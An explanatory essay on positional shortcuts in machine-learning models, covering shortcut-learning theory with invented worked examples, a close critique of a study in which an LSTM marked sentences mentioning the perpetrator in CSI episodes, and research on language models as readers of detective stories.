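# Positional shortcuts: how models learn where a key fact usually appears instead of what the text implies

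## What a positional shortcut is and how training produces one

A detective story usually names the culprit near the end, and a news report usually gives its main point in the opening lines. A machine-learning model trained on thousands of such documents can learn these conventions and predict from them. For example, it may predict that a sentence names the culprit because the sentence is near the end of a detective story. A positional shortcut is the use of such a convention in place of the content that should decide the answer. The problem is easy to miss because the predictions are often right. It becomes visible when a document breaks the convention. Given a story with no crime, the model may still name a culprit with its usual confidence, as a 2018 model trained on a television crime series did.

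A positional shortcut is one kind of *shortcut*, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when the regularity it relies on is absent. In one of their examples, which doesn't involve position, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone, and it had learned rather little about the disease.

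Position can be a shortcut, as the metal token was. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they removed the link between shape and corner, its accuracy fell to chance. Shape, the number of white pixels and location all sorted the training pictures correctly, so nothing in those pictures indicated which of the three the network was meant to use.

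A *positional regularity* is the tendency of relevant facts in a dataset to appear in certain places. A model takes a *positional shortcut* when it uses this regularity instead of the content of the text. *Position bias* is a broader term for any dependence of a model's output on where information appears, including dependence that comes from the architecture and would remain if the data were perfectly balanced.

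### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who blame a model's mistake on position are usually making three claims. For a model that identifies culprits in detective stories, the claims are that culprits appear late in the training stories, that the model's predictions depend on how late a character appears, and that this dependence produces wrong answers. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish the shortcut opportunity in the data, the decision rule the network learns, and how that rule generalises.

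Counting positions in the corpus settles the first claim. The second needs an experiment on the model, such as moving a fact while leaving everything else unchanged. The third needs documents in which the convention fails. None of these claims implies the next, so a count of positions can't by itself explain a model's mistake. The star and moon pictures contained a perfect positional regularity, yet Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, whose design makes location hard to use, would not have taken the shortcut. The fully connected network did take it, and this caused no errors until someone changed the pictures. The reverse inference can also fail. A model that misses facts in the middle of a document has a position bias, but the training documents may not have caused it.

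### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of all sentences in a collection of detective stories mention the culprit. In the last tenth of each story the share is 60%, so elsewhere it is about 4.4%. A model has to estimate the probability that each sentence mentions the culprit.

Training adjusts the model to lower its *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that uses only the overall rate of 10% has an average log loss of 0.325 nats per sentence. A model that also uses whether the sentence lies in the last tenth, without using any of its text, has an average loss of 0.231 nats. This rule has only one yes-or-no input and two numbers to learn, and it lowers the loss by 29%.

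Bayes' theorem splits the best possible prediction into two parts:

log-odds(mention, given text and position) = log-odds(mention, given position) + evidence from the text

The first part is the positional prior. The second is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of this text if the sentence mentions the culprit, divided by its probability if the sentence does not. The prior is +0.41 in the last tenth (odds of 1.5 to 1) and −3.07 elsewhere (odds of about 1 to 21.5). The difference is 3.47, so entering the last tenth multiplies the odds by about 32, regardless of the text.

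| Evidence from the text | Probability in the last tenth | Probability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 against a mention | 13% | 0.5% |
| None either way | 60% | 4.4% |
| 10 to 1 for a mention | 94% | 32% |

A sentence near the end with no evidence gets nearly twice the probability of an earlier sentence with strong evidence.

In a 200-sentence story where the dead man fell down the stairs by himself, no sentence mentions a culprit. If the model finds no evidence either way in the text, it still gives each of the last 20 sentences a 60% chance of mentioning one. Its probabilities add up to twelve mentions there and eight in the rest of the story. With a 50% cut-off, it wrongly flags all 20 closing sentences. The same cut-off appears to work reasonably well on ordinary stories, where 60% of the flagged sentences do mention the culprit and the flags cover 60% of all mentions.

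A human reader would take the accident as overwhelming evidence that there is no culprit, and a model could reach the same conclusion with a negative evidence term large enough to outweigh the prior. But if every training story has a culprit, learning to recognise a story without one never lowers the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't push the model to learn such a term.

### Why position is easy to learn

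Position is worth learning because it lowers the loss, but learning to use the evidence in the text would lower it further. The lower loss therefore does not explain why a network would learn position before the evidence, or instead of it.

Models learn positional shortcuts partly because they don't have to work out where each word is. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on attention, an operation in which each word draws information from the others. Attention alone ignores word order, so designers usually supply position explicitly. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified attention layer in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. Its input combines each word with a fixed vector for its place in the sequence, so position is available from the first layer. Older recurrent networks don't need position supplied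 separately because they process words in sequence.

Using position also takes little computation. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) shows that a single layer with a single attention head can fetch the symbol at a requested position. One head can also solve the paper's task of fetching by symbol instead of by position, so simple word matching is no harder in this sense. Working out who killed the dead man is harder, because it may require combining an alibi from one chapter, a train timetable from another and a lie about the timetable from a third.

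In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets of 3,200 training examples with two hidden features. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was usually less reliable, but they made it easier to extract by scaling up its signal. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, the networks relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The effect grew with the depth of the network and was nearly absent in linear models.

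In their mathematical account of an idealised two-layer network, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of its scale in the input and the distance it puts between the classes, which rises with predictivity. A less predictive feature can therefore have more influence than a more predictive one if its scale is large enough. They also varied nesting, their term for the number of nonlinear transformations the network must undo to recover a feature, and found that more nesting of the core feature also increased the bias. Position has almost no nesting by this measure, whereas a network must undo a great many transformations to recover the identity of a murderer.

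That last step is an extrapolation, since Hermann and colleagues tested number vectors and images, not stories. Two later papers bear on how far it holds. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares plain feed-forward networks with transformers on data whose features have set predictivity and availability, and finds that the transformers prefer simple features more strongly. The same preference also made them less prone to fitting noise. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the true label also raised the shortcut's measured availability. Predictivity and availability are therefore not independent, and a stronger positional regularity in a dataset may make position both more predictive and easier to use.

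In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found direct evidence of positional shortcuts in models that answer a question by marking a span in a passage. They trained the models only on examples that three shortcuts could all solve: take the answer from the first sentence, take it from the sentence that most resembles the question, or take the only entity of the right type (the only date, say, for a "when" question). Then they tested the models on examples where just one of the three worked. Both models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored highest on both datasets when only the position shortcut worked, and most of that skill appeared within the first several hundred training steps. The models also learned the other two shortcuts to some extent.

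Shinoda and colleagues also estimated how many bits a model needs to learn the labels when only one shortcut is valid. BERT on the NaturalQuestions dataset needed 6.28 kilobits for position, 11.76 for type matching and 12.24 for word matching. But RoBERTa on another dataset, SQuAD, needed fewer bits for word matching than for position, 3.73 kilobits against 4.22.

The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that networks may be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, rather than towards simple patterns as such. In natural data, the frequent patterns also tend to be the simple ones. The two explanations are hard to distinguish for story endings, because every story has an ending, while any particular clue appears in only one story.

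### What more training data changes

Several results indicate that a network that learns position first can learn to use the text once it has enough data. Cui and colleagues exactly solved a one-layer model, in the limit of very large inputs, for a task that depends on both the positions and the meanings of words. When there are few training examples relative to the size of the word vectors, the solution with the lowest training loss attends by position. Once that ratio passes a threshold, the best solution switches abruptly to attending by meaning. So with little data, a positional rule can be the best available fit rather than the result of a badly tuned optimiser. However, the words in this model are random and unrelated to one another, unlike those in a real story.

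Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when such a switch should come. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the length of its description plus, for each training example, the bits needed to correct its predictions. The description is a one-off cost and the corrections grow with the data, so a complicated but accurate rule overtakes a simple one at

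N = (extra description length of the complicated rule) ÷ (loss per example that it saves)

To continue with invented numbers, suppose a model that uses the content of the stories reaches 0.100 nats per sentence, against 0.231 for position alone, but takes 10,000 more nats to describe. Its total description becomes shorter after 10,000 ÷ 0.131, or about 76,000 sentences, which is about 380 stories of 200 sentences each. With less data, the positional rule compresses better. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which trained networks changed features correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976). Whether the theory's predictions are as accurate for text remains open.

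They also found that, past a certain size, more data can push a learner away from the robust rule and towards one that exploits every cue in the training distribution, whether or not the cue is reliable elsewhere. In their experiment this took a lot of data, because the unreliable cue was a large bank of watermark patterns that the network had to memorise. A model that already reads the text has very little more to learn to use position as well. As long as position lowers the loss at all, the formula predicts that the model will adopt the combined rule almost immediately, with hardly any amount of data at which it would read the text and ignore position. More stories of the same kind improve the evidence term but don't change the positional prior.

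Exceptions can shift the balance. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is the predicted probability minus the outcome. Before the invented model learns about position, an early mention of the culprit produces a gradient of magnitude 0.9, and an early sentence without one produces 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Afterwards the magnitudes are about 0.956 and 0.044, and the ratio is 21.5 to 1. Sentences that position predicts well now contribute less to the training signal, and exceptions make up a larger share of it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms and argues that in capable models it can be enough to overcome the preference for the simple feature. The mechanism requires counterexamples, and a training set in which the culprit always appears at the end has none.

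### When using position is correct

Relying on position can still be rational. If the documents a model will process come from the same distribution as its training documents, and only average accuracy matters, a predictor that ignores position discards useful information. For example, a tool that skims thousands of conventional detective stories for the reveal should look at the end first. Hermann and colleagues account for this in their measure of *shortcut bias*. They note that some reliance on a shortcut is optimal when it correlates with the core feature, so they count only the reliance that exceeds that of the best possible classifier.

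By that standard, a model can err by relying on position more than the training data warrant. It can also rely on position exactly as much as they warrant and still fail because the data have changed. Suppose we apply the invented model that uses only position to stories that reveal the culprit at the start, in 60% of sentences in the first tenth and 4.4% of sentences elsewhere. Its log loss rises from 0.231 to 0.424 nats. Predicting the overall rate of 10% for every sentence would still give 0.325 nats. The model, though perfectly calibrated on its original data, goes from 29% better than that baseline to 30% worse.

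Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), who studied question-answering models in *Look at the First Sentence*, grant that exploiting the positions of answers can improve the score on a test set with the same pattern. They argue that a model still should not learn to do it, because nobody can guarantee that real documents will follow that pattern. This is a judgement about which failures matter, and someone searching a fixed archive could reasonably decide otherwise.

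The other kind of error can occur even when the documents stay the same, because a reader can misinterpret the model's output. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability that a closing sentence mentions the culprit, that may accurately reflect how often sentences in that position do so. But a user who wants to know what the clues imply will read it as an assessment of the clues, which may not have affected it at all. Average scores over a test set cannot reveal the difference, because relying on position also improves the score there.

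Priors of this sort, which a model acquires by predicting text, can affect its answers even on tasks with exactly one right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both. The experiment varied the probability of the sentence, not the position of anything in a document, so it is related to positional shortcuts but doesn't test them directly.

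### Position relative to what

A model that has learned to look "near the end" may have learned any of several things. *Absolute position* counts from the start, as in the 46th sentence or the 300th word. *Position relative to document length* is a proportion, like the last tenth in the example. Sentence 46 is in the last tenth of a 50-sentence story but in the first tenth of a 500-sentence one. If all the training documents are about the same length, both measures pick out the same sentences, so the training data fits either one. In a longer document, they pick out different sentences.

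A classifier that receives a whole document can work out that a sentence is nine tenths of the way through. A language model that predicts one word at a time, left to right, cannot measure how much text is still to come. The approaching end has to be inferred from signs in the text, such as a detective gathering everyone in the library, so the model's estimate of position depends partly on content.

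An experiment by Ko and colleagues shows why a positional shortcut is hard to define. They trained models on passages whose answers all lay in the first sentence, and the models did badly on answers elsewhere. When they cut each training passage off after its first sentence, most of the lost performance came back, even though the answers were still the same distance from the start. They conclude that the effect depends on how answers are distributed relative to the length of the sequence. In other words, the harm came from the long stretches of text after the first sentence in which the models never saw an answer.

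Another kind of position is *position relative to other words*. In "the cook killed the gardener", the noun before the verb names the killer, so swapping the two nouns changes who killed whom. This is grammar, and a model needs it to read. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) makes a related distinction between positional heads, which attend to specific locations in the sequence, and symbolic heads, which attend to specific symbols wherever they appear. A positional head that always attends to the previous word may be helping the model process grammar. Evidence that a model uses position is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of position it uses, and whether that position helps determine what a sentence means or only predicts what sentences in that place usually contain.

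## Naming the culprit in a television crime series

The model that kept naming a culprit in an episode without one comes from a study of *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, an American television series about a forensic team in Las Vegas. In *Whodunnit?* (2017; journal version 2018), Frermann, Cohen and Lapata proposed the series as a test of language understanding. Each episode is about who committed a crime, and the answer is normally revealed by the end. A viewer has to gather evidence from dialogue, pictures and sound, and revise their suspicions as more comes in. Frermann and colleagues wanted a model to do the same. They weren't looking for positional shortcuts, and they discuss the episode without a culprit only briefly, late in the paper.

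### The episodes and the viewers

The dataset consists of 39 episodes from the first five seasons, each about 43 minutes long, with the video aligned to screenplays from a transcript website. Nineteen episodes follow one case and twenty follow two, which makes 59 cases. Of these, 51 are murders, four are accidents, two are suicides and two are something else. An average case has 689 sentences, counting spoken lines and descriptions of what the camera shows, and 89 of them mention the perpetrator. Cases range from 228 to 1,209 sentences, and at least one never mentions a perpetrator.

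Three postgraduate students, none of them regular viewers of the series, provided the human guesses. The video stopped every three minutes so that each student could read the screenplay for the part they had just seen and mark every sentence they believed mentioned the perpetrator. They could also press a button at any time when they thought they knew who did it, and press it again if they changed their mind.

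After the episode, the same student went through the screenplay again, now knowing the answer, and tagged each name, description or pronoun that referred to the perpetrator, a suspect or anyone else. These tags serve as the correct answers, and a sentence counts as mentioning the perpetrator if at least one of its words does. To check reliability, two students annotated the same three episodes. Their agreement was 0.90 for the perpetrator tags and 0.74 for the guesses on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

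This procedure gave the students a small advantage over the model, because they watched each three-minute block, about 7% of an episode, before marking any of its sentences. The model had to label each sentence using only that sentence and the ones before it.

Frermann, Cohen and Lapata (2018) have their model estimate the probability that each sentence mentions the perpetrator, rather than choose the culprit from the cast. In their conference slides, they give two reasons. To choose from the cast, the model would first have to work out which words refer to which character, and because the number of characters differs between episodes, its scores would be hard to compare.

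This means the model never names anyone. It can mark a sentence about the victim's husband in one scene and a sentence about her business partner in the next, without having to choose between them. The task also makes position more useful. Knowing that a sentence comes near the end may help a good deal in predicting whether it mentions the culprit, though it helps little in working out which of twenty characters is guilty.

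### A network that reads the episode in order

The model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was widely used for text before transformers. It reads one sentence at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new content)

The network computes the new content and both gates from the current sentence and its previous output. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1 for every entry in the memory. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the memory passes to the next step almost unchanged, so a detail from an early scene can in principle affect a prediction hundreds of sentences later. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output, which a final layer turns into a probability.

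For each sentence, the network received a summary of the words, one video frame from the middle of the sentence's time span, and short samples of the soundtrack, which contained music and noises but no speech. The network did not receive the speaker's name, which made the task considerably harder. For example, "I wanted to buy it" mentions the perpetrator when the killer says it but not when a police officer does. The network had to infer which case applied from the surrounding lines and the other inputs.

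An LSTM can keep track of position by counting. If both gates and the new content are 1, the memory entry rises by one at every step. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found that LSTMs learn to count this way. They trained one to recognise a run of one letter followed by an equally long run of another. The training runs had at most 100 letters each, but the network correctly handled runs of up to 256 letters before small counting errors built up.

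Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, found that an LSTM trained on real text to recall the middle word of a 300-word sequence had learned to count the words it read. A linear formula applied to its memory recovered the number of words read so far almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Counting helps with both this task and naming the culprit, but Frermann and colleagues did not check whether their own network had learned to count.

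Counting sentences from the start is a poor way to tell how close a case is to its end, since the shortest case ends at sentence 228, which is less than a fifth of the way through the longest. The LSTM would also need signs that the end is near, such as a confession scene or a change in the music.

### Scores over whole cases

Frermann and colleagues trained the network on 47 cases and tested it on six others, repeating this with five different splits. They kept six more cases for a final test, and all figures below are percentages for those six. *Precision* is the share of marked sentences that mention the perpetrator, and *recall* is the share of sentences mentioning the perpetrator that were marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

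| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every sentence with a personal pronoun | 19.5 | 77.2 | 31.1 |
| Network without memory, all inputs | 38.5 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, text only | 36.9 | 50.4 | 42.3 |
| LSTM, all inputs | 42.8 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| Human viewers | 76.3 | 60.2 | 67.3 |

The network scores may be slightly flattering, because they come from the best of 100 passes through the training data.

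Most of the gap between the LSTM and the humans is in precision. Across the five earlier splits, average recall was nearly the same, at 49.7% for the LSTM and 49.4% for the humans, but average precision was 40.6% for the LSTM and 74.1% for the humans. From these averages, we estimate that the LSTM marked roughly 16% of all sentences and the humans roughly 9%, while the true share is about 13%. The LSTM therefore marked nearly twice as many sentences as the humans to find about the same number of mentions.

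The network without memory classifies each sentence separately, and it scored 6.4 points lower than the LSTM with the same inputs. Frermann and colleagues conclude that information from earlier in the episode is essential. That may be right, but the LSTM's memory can store a count of sentences as well as clues. Giving the memoryless network each sentence's position in the case could help test this. If that closed most of the gap, the LSTM's memory was probably mainly tracking position.

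The study has no position-only baseline, which would use a sentence's position and ignore its content. If the six final cases have the usual share of mentions of the culprit, the LSTM marked about 15% of their sentences and found about half of the mentions. A rule that marked the last 15% of every case would score just as well if half of all mentions were in that part.

*Analysing the Memorability of a Procedural Crime-Drama TV Series, CSI* (Cummins, Sweeney and Smeaton, 2022) describes the public data files, which give each word's case, sentence number, start and end times, and whether it refers to the killer. Anyone with the files could easily check where mentions of the killer fall by counting them in each tenth of a case.

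Frermann also worked on a later study, *Screenplay Summarization Using Latent Narrative Structure* (Papalampidi, Keller and colleagues, 2020), that did include position-only baselines for these 39 episodes, but for a different task. Its models were trained to pick the roughly 30% of scenes that belong in a summary. Taking the first 30% of each episode gave an F1 of 30.7, about the same as choosing at random. Taking the last 30% gave 39.9, almost halfway from chance to the best model's 52.0.

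But a scene that matters for the summary doesn't necessarily mention the perpetrator, and their results suggest that mentions of the perpetrator may not be so concentrated at the end. Their model also predicted which scenes were the major turning points. Of the scenes that annotators picked for revealing the motive, 56% were at or next to the predicted climax. Of those picked for revealing the perpetrator, under 3% were, and more matched a turning point around the middle of the story. This evidence is only indirect because the turning points are predictions.

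### Precision at the end of an episode

Frermann and colleagues also measured precision in the final 10% of 30 test episodes. The model averaged about 60% and the humans about 85%. These became the study's best-known results. The BBC article *AI computers learn to spot the killer in CSI episodes* reported that the AI correctly identified the perpetrator 60% of the time during the final part of an episode.

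About 60% of the closing sentences the model marked mentioned the perpetrator, which doesn't mean the model solved 60% of the cases. In an interview for Digital Trends' *Algorithm learns to predict the perp on 'CSI' by binge-watching episodes*, Frermann pointed out that the episode has presumably revealed who did it by then. So the measure has little to do with solving the mystery early.

The 60% figure is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the share of closing sentences that mention the perpetrator. Over whole cases, the share is about 13%. If it were also 13% at the end, the model's marks would raise the odds of a mention about tenfold, which would be impressive. If it were 45%, they would raise the odds less than twofold. If it were 60%, a program that marked every closing sentence without reading any of them would do as well as the model. The true share is probably well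 above 13%, since Frermann and colleagues describe discussion of the perpetrator at the very end as a recurring pattern.

The human score shows that people distinguished mentions from other sentences better than the model did, but not how much of the model's 60% came from the ending being full of mentions. Precision also ignores the mentions that a predictor misses, so a model that marked only one closing sentence would score 100% if that sentence was a mention.

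The model scored 0% on two of the 30 episodes. One involves a suicide, and the other has a perpetrator who isn't mentioned in the final 10%. In both, any mark near the end is wrong. Without these two episodes, the model's average would be about 64%.

### The early guesses

Across the 30 test episodes, the model first correctly marked a mention of the culprit at sentence 141 on average, while the humans first did so at sentence 423. This rules out the crudest positional shortcut, which is marking nothing until the ending and then marking everything.

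However, an early correct mark may come from frequent guessing rather than skill. Suppose a program marks 16% of sentences at random, the same share as the model, and true mentions are spread evenly through the case. About one sentence in 49 would then be a correct mark, so the program would get its first one at around sentence 49, well before the model did. It would probably take longer if true mentions are rarer at the start.

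The humans were more careful. One student pressed the red button 6.1 times per episode on average, and the other two pressed it 2.9 and 3.7 times. Frermann and colleagues compare the model to the first student, an eager viewer who guesses early and changes their mind often.

They also plotted the model's behaviour over two episodes. In one, the first true mention came at about sentence 30, the model's first guess at about 190 and the human's first guess at about 300. They found that the model's early guesses closely followed the pattern of true mentions and concluded that these guesses were meaningful predictions, not noise.

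The plots are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count only correct guesses. A guess can be correct only where there is a true mention, so even a curve of random guesses would tend to rise and fall with the mentions. A fairer plot would include the wrong guesses too.

The memoryless network is better evidence that content matters. It could not count sentences, but 38.5% of the sentences it marked did mention the perpetrator, about three times the share among all sentences and twice the pronoun rule's figure. So the words, picture and sound of a single sentence carry a lot of information about whether it mentions the perpetrator. Some of that information may be indirectly about position, since a confession both mentions the culprit and signals that the episode is nearly over.

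### The episode without a perpetrator

Frermann and colleagues then looked at an episode in which the apparent murder victim turns out to have died by suicide. There is no perpetrator, so every mark is a mistake. Both the model and the human viewer marked sentences early on, understandably, since the investigators also start out looking for a killer. After about two thirds of the episode, the viewer realised that nobody else was involved and stopped, but the model went on marking sentences until the end.

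They call this "presumably an artifact of the recurring pattern of discussing the perpetrator" at the very end of an episode, which means they suspect a positional shortcut. Their slides have a different emphasis and describe both the model and the humans as "primed to expect a crime". That expectation applies to the whole series and need not get stronger towards the end of an episode.

The word "presumably" is appropriate because the result comes from one episode and one viewer, and it doesn't show that position caused the marks. If the model relied on position, its marks should become more frequent near the end, by more than the content of the sentences can explain. Frermann and colleagues report only that the marks continued to the end, which would also happen if the model marked sentences at a constant rate throughout.

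The model may have learned to mark suspects wherever they appear. In a sample of 27 sentences from an ordinary episode, included in the slides, the model marked six. Three marks were right, and two of those were on an investigator's questions to the real culprit. Two of the wrong ones were on lines that another investigator addressed to an innocent estate agent, and the third was on a sentence that described an investigator crouching down. In another episode, the model marked plausible-looking sentences in a conversation with a suspect who had not committed the murder. Frermann told the BBC that the model "suspects participants in the plot more eagerly" than people do. If investigators kept questioning people late in the suicide episode, this tendency alone could have led the model to keep marking sentences.

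The training data may also have given the model too few examples to learn when to stop. The whole dataset contains only two suicides, so when one is the test case, the 47 training cases include at most one other, plus perhaps an accident for which nobody was to blame. As in the previous section's invented example, the model would have had little chance to learn evidence that outweighs its prior. This would explain why the model kept marking sentences, but not why it marked those particular ones. The lack of examples, a positional shortcut and a habit of marking suspects could therefore all have contributed.

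The other episode with 0% precision at the end may be more informative, although the paper mentions it only in passing. It has a perpetrator, so the shortage of culprit-free training cases is a less plausible explanation. If the model marked closing sentences even though none mentioned the perpetrator, that would fit a positional shortcut well. But some scoring programs also record 0% when a model marks nothing, and the model could have been marking innocent suspects there too.

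A positional shortcut is a reasonable guess on this evidence, but the habit of marking suspects explains the suicide episode about equally well and has more direct support in the sample outputs.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest experiment needs no new training or annotation. The students tagged mentions of both the perpetrator and innocent suspects, but Frermann and colleagues did not use the innocent-suspect tags in their experiments. One could take sentences that mention only innocent suspects from the early, middle and final parts of ordinary episodes, and compare how often the model wrongly marks them as mentioning the perpetrator. The sentences would have to be similar, for example all from interrogations, because late scenes with innocent suspects may be unusual. The table gives the predictions for this and two other experiments.

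| Experiment | Prediction if position drives the marks | Prediction if a habit of marking suspects drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Compare marks on innocent suspects early and late in ordinary episodes | More marks late | Similar rates throughout |
| Move late interrogations in the suicide episode to the middle | Fewer marks on the same sentences | About as many marks |
| Train on cases with the final 10% cut off, then test on the whole suicide episode | Fewer marks near the end than before | Marks continue as before |

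Moving an interrogation also changes what the LSTM has read before it, which could affect the marks for reasons unrelated to position. Swapping the interrogation with different blocks of equal length from the middle, one at a time, would help average out that effect. The model may also recognise the end of an episode by the closing music and images instead of by counting, so it would help to leave these in place in some versions and move them with the dialogue in others.

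Testing the effect of the missing culprit-free cases requires more data. The dataset covers only 39 of the series' 337 episodes, so annotators could look for more suicides and blameless accidents in the rest. One copy of the model would train with these cases added, and another with the same number of extra murders, to control for the benefit of having more data. If only the first copy stopped marking sentences once the investigators had ruled out a killer, the original model probably kept marking them because it lacked such examples.

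## Large language models as readers of detective stories

The network that Frermann and colleagues trained on a crime series only marked sentences, whereas a language model has to produce a name when the next word of a novel is the murderer's name. In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used this example to explain to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, why he thought that more accurate prediction leads to more understanding. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say who did it, and the model has to predict the name.

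Sutskever was more cautious about GPT-4 itself. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), a summary of the conversation, he suggested that reasoning was hard to define and that the ability might still be to come.

A correct name is good evidence of understanding only if the model has no easier way to get it. The model may have memorized the answer, since the training data may include the novel or a summary that gives away the ending. It could also rely on genre conventions, such as the first person the police arrest being innocent. Where the suspects appeared earlier in the novel might help too, even though the detective's words in Sutskever's example already make it clear that the culprit's name comes next. If culprits usually enter in the opening chapters, and the main suspect two thirds of the way through is usually innocent, a model could rule out much of the cast without using the clues.

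Training also gives a model little direct reward for solving the case. If there are four suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when the culprit is named. Perfect deduction would lower the loss by only that amount, which averages less than 0.00002 nats per word over a novel of 80,000 words. A model can therefore be very good at predicting text but bad at predicting the culprit's name. If models learn to solve mysteries, it is probably because the same skills help them predict many other words.

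### Clues and outside information

*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) offers a way to separate these sources of information. Its *reader model* takes a story up to a given paragraph and returns each suspect's probability of being the culprit. The probabilities for one suspect, plotted paragraph by paragraph, form a *reading curve*. For a naive reader of a typical whodunit, the true culprit's curve starts at about an even guess among the suspects, falls as suspicion shifts to someone else, and jumps to nearly 1 at the reveal.

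An *internal* reader uses only the clues, while an *external* reader may also use information from outside the story, such as the habits of the genre or the author. Wagner and colleagues count position as outside information because a reader can see that few pages remain, but the detective can't.

In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, suspicion builds around the victim's stepson, Ralph Paton, but the killer is the narrator, Dr Sheppard. A careful reader may stop suspecting Paton after noticing the evasions in Sheppard's account. An experienced reader may reach the same correct conclusion without using the clues, because Paton looks guilty and there are a hundred pages left.

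| Reader | What it may use | How Wagner and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gullible | Clues at face value | The model o3-mini, with instructions to treat the events as real and ignore the writer's interests |
| Brilliant | Clues, interpreted as well as possible | No estimate |
| Experienced | Anything, including earlier stories by the same generator | The model Gemini 3 Flash, with a description of how the stories are made |
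| Know-it-all | Full knowledge of how the stories are written | Repeated continuations by the model that wrote the story |

They measure how uninformed a reader is by comparing its probabilities with those of the know-it-all:

H = −Σ p\*(y) log p(y)

p\*(y) is the know-it-all's probability that suspect y is guilty, and p(y) is the reader's. Suppose the clues leave two equally likely suspects, but the author makes the less obvious one guilty nine times out of ten. The brilliant reader gives each suspect 50% and has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats. The know-it-all gives the less obvious suspect 90% and has an expected loss of 0.325. The difference of 0.368 nats is the value of knowing the author's habits. Stories have *clue sufficiency* when the brilliant reader gains about as much from each paragraph as the know-it-all does, so outside information adds almost nothing. The experiments can't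 directly measure the difference between the two because they have no estimate of the brilliant reader.

Wagner and colleagues also prove an inequality that helps explain why outside information is so useful in this genre:

how far the reader is misled + information in the clues ≤ how far the reader falls short of the brilliant reader

The first term is how much worse the reader does than an even guess. An author who wants informative clues and a misled reader must therefore write clues that the reader will misinterpret, usually by making an innocent person look guilty. Once this becomes a convention, readers can exploit it by doubting that the obvious suspect is guilty.

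### Accuracy and the timing of the reveal

The experiments score a reader M by its accuracy over all L paragraphs of a story:

A(M) = (1/L) Σ 1[M's top suspect after paragraph i is the true culprit]

The bracket is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. The *surprise score* is 1 minus the gullible reader's accuracy. Wagner and colleagues' baseline predictor guesses evenly among the suspects until the reveal and gives the right answer from then on.

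These scores depend heavily on when the reveal comes. In a 25-paragraph story with four suspects, the baseline scores 0.34 if the reveal is in paragraph 23 and 0.64 if it is in paragraph 13. Among the stories that language models wrote for the study, the gullible reader's surprise score was 0.798 for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.352 for those by Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the published scores imply baseline accuracies of 0.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories and 0.62 for Gemini 1.5 Flash's, so Gemini 1.5 Flash revealed the culprit much earlier. More than half of the difference in surprise would have appeared even if the gullible reader had guessed at random.

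Wagner and colleagues checked whether timing alone could explain how surprised people felt. They built a "super-naive" reader that never names the culprit before the reveal, so its surprise score depends only on when the reveal comes. That score had no correlation with people's surprise ratings (−0.005), while the ordinary gullible reader's score had a weak one (0.152). So the ordinary score captures something about misdirection.

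### Poirot, Holmes and their human readers

Wagner and colleagues also tested ten of Christie's Hercule Poirot stories and nine of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, each divided into about 25 passages. The average surprise score was 0.642 for Poirot and 0.342 for Holmes, so the gullible reader had the right suspect after about 36% of the Poirot passages and 66% of the Holmes passages. They attribute the difference to Christie's skill at misdirection, but they also note that the reader may know the culprit from the outset in a story about how a crime was done, as they consider the Holmes stories to be. Without a baseline for the real stories, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the culprit being identified early.

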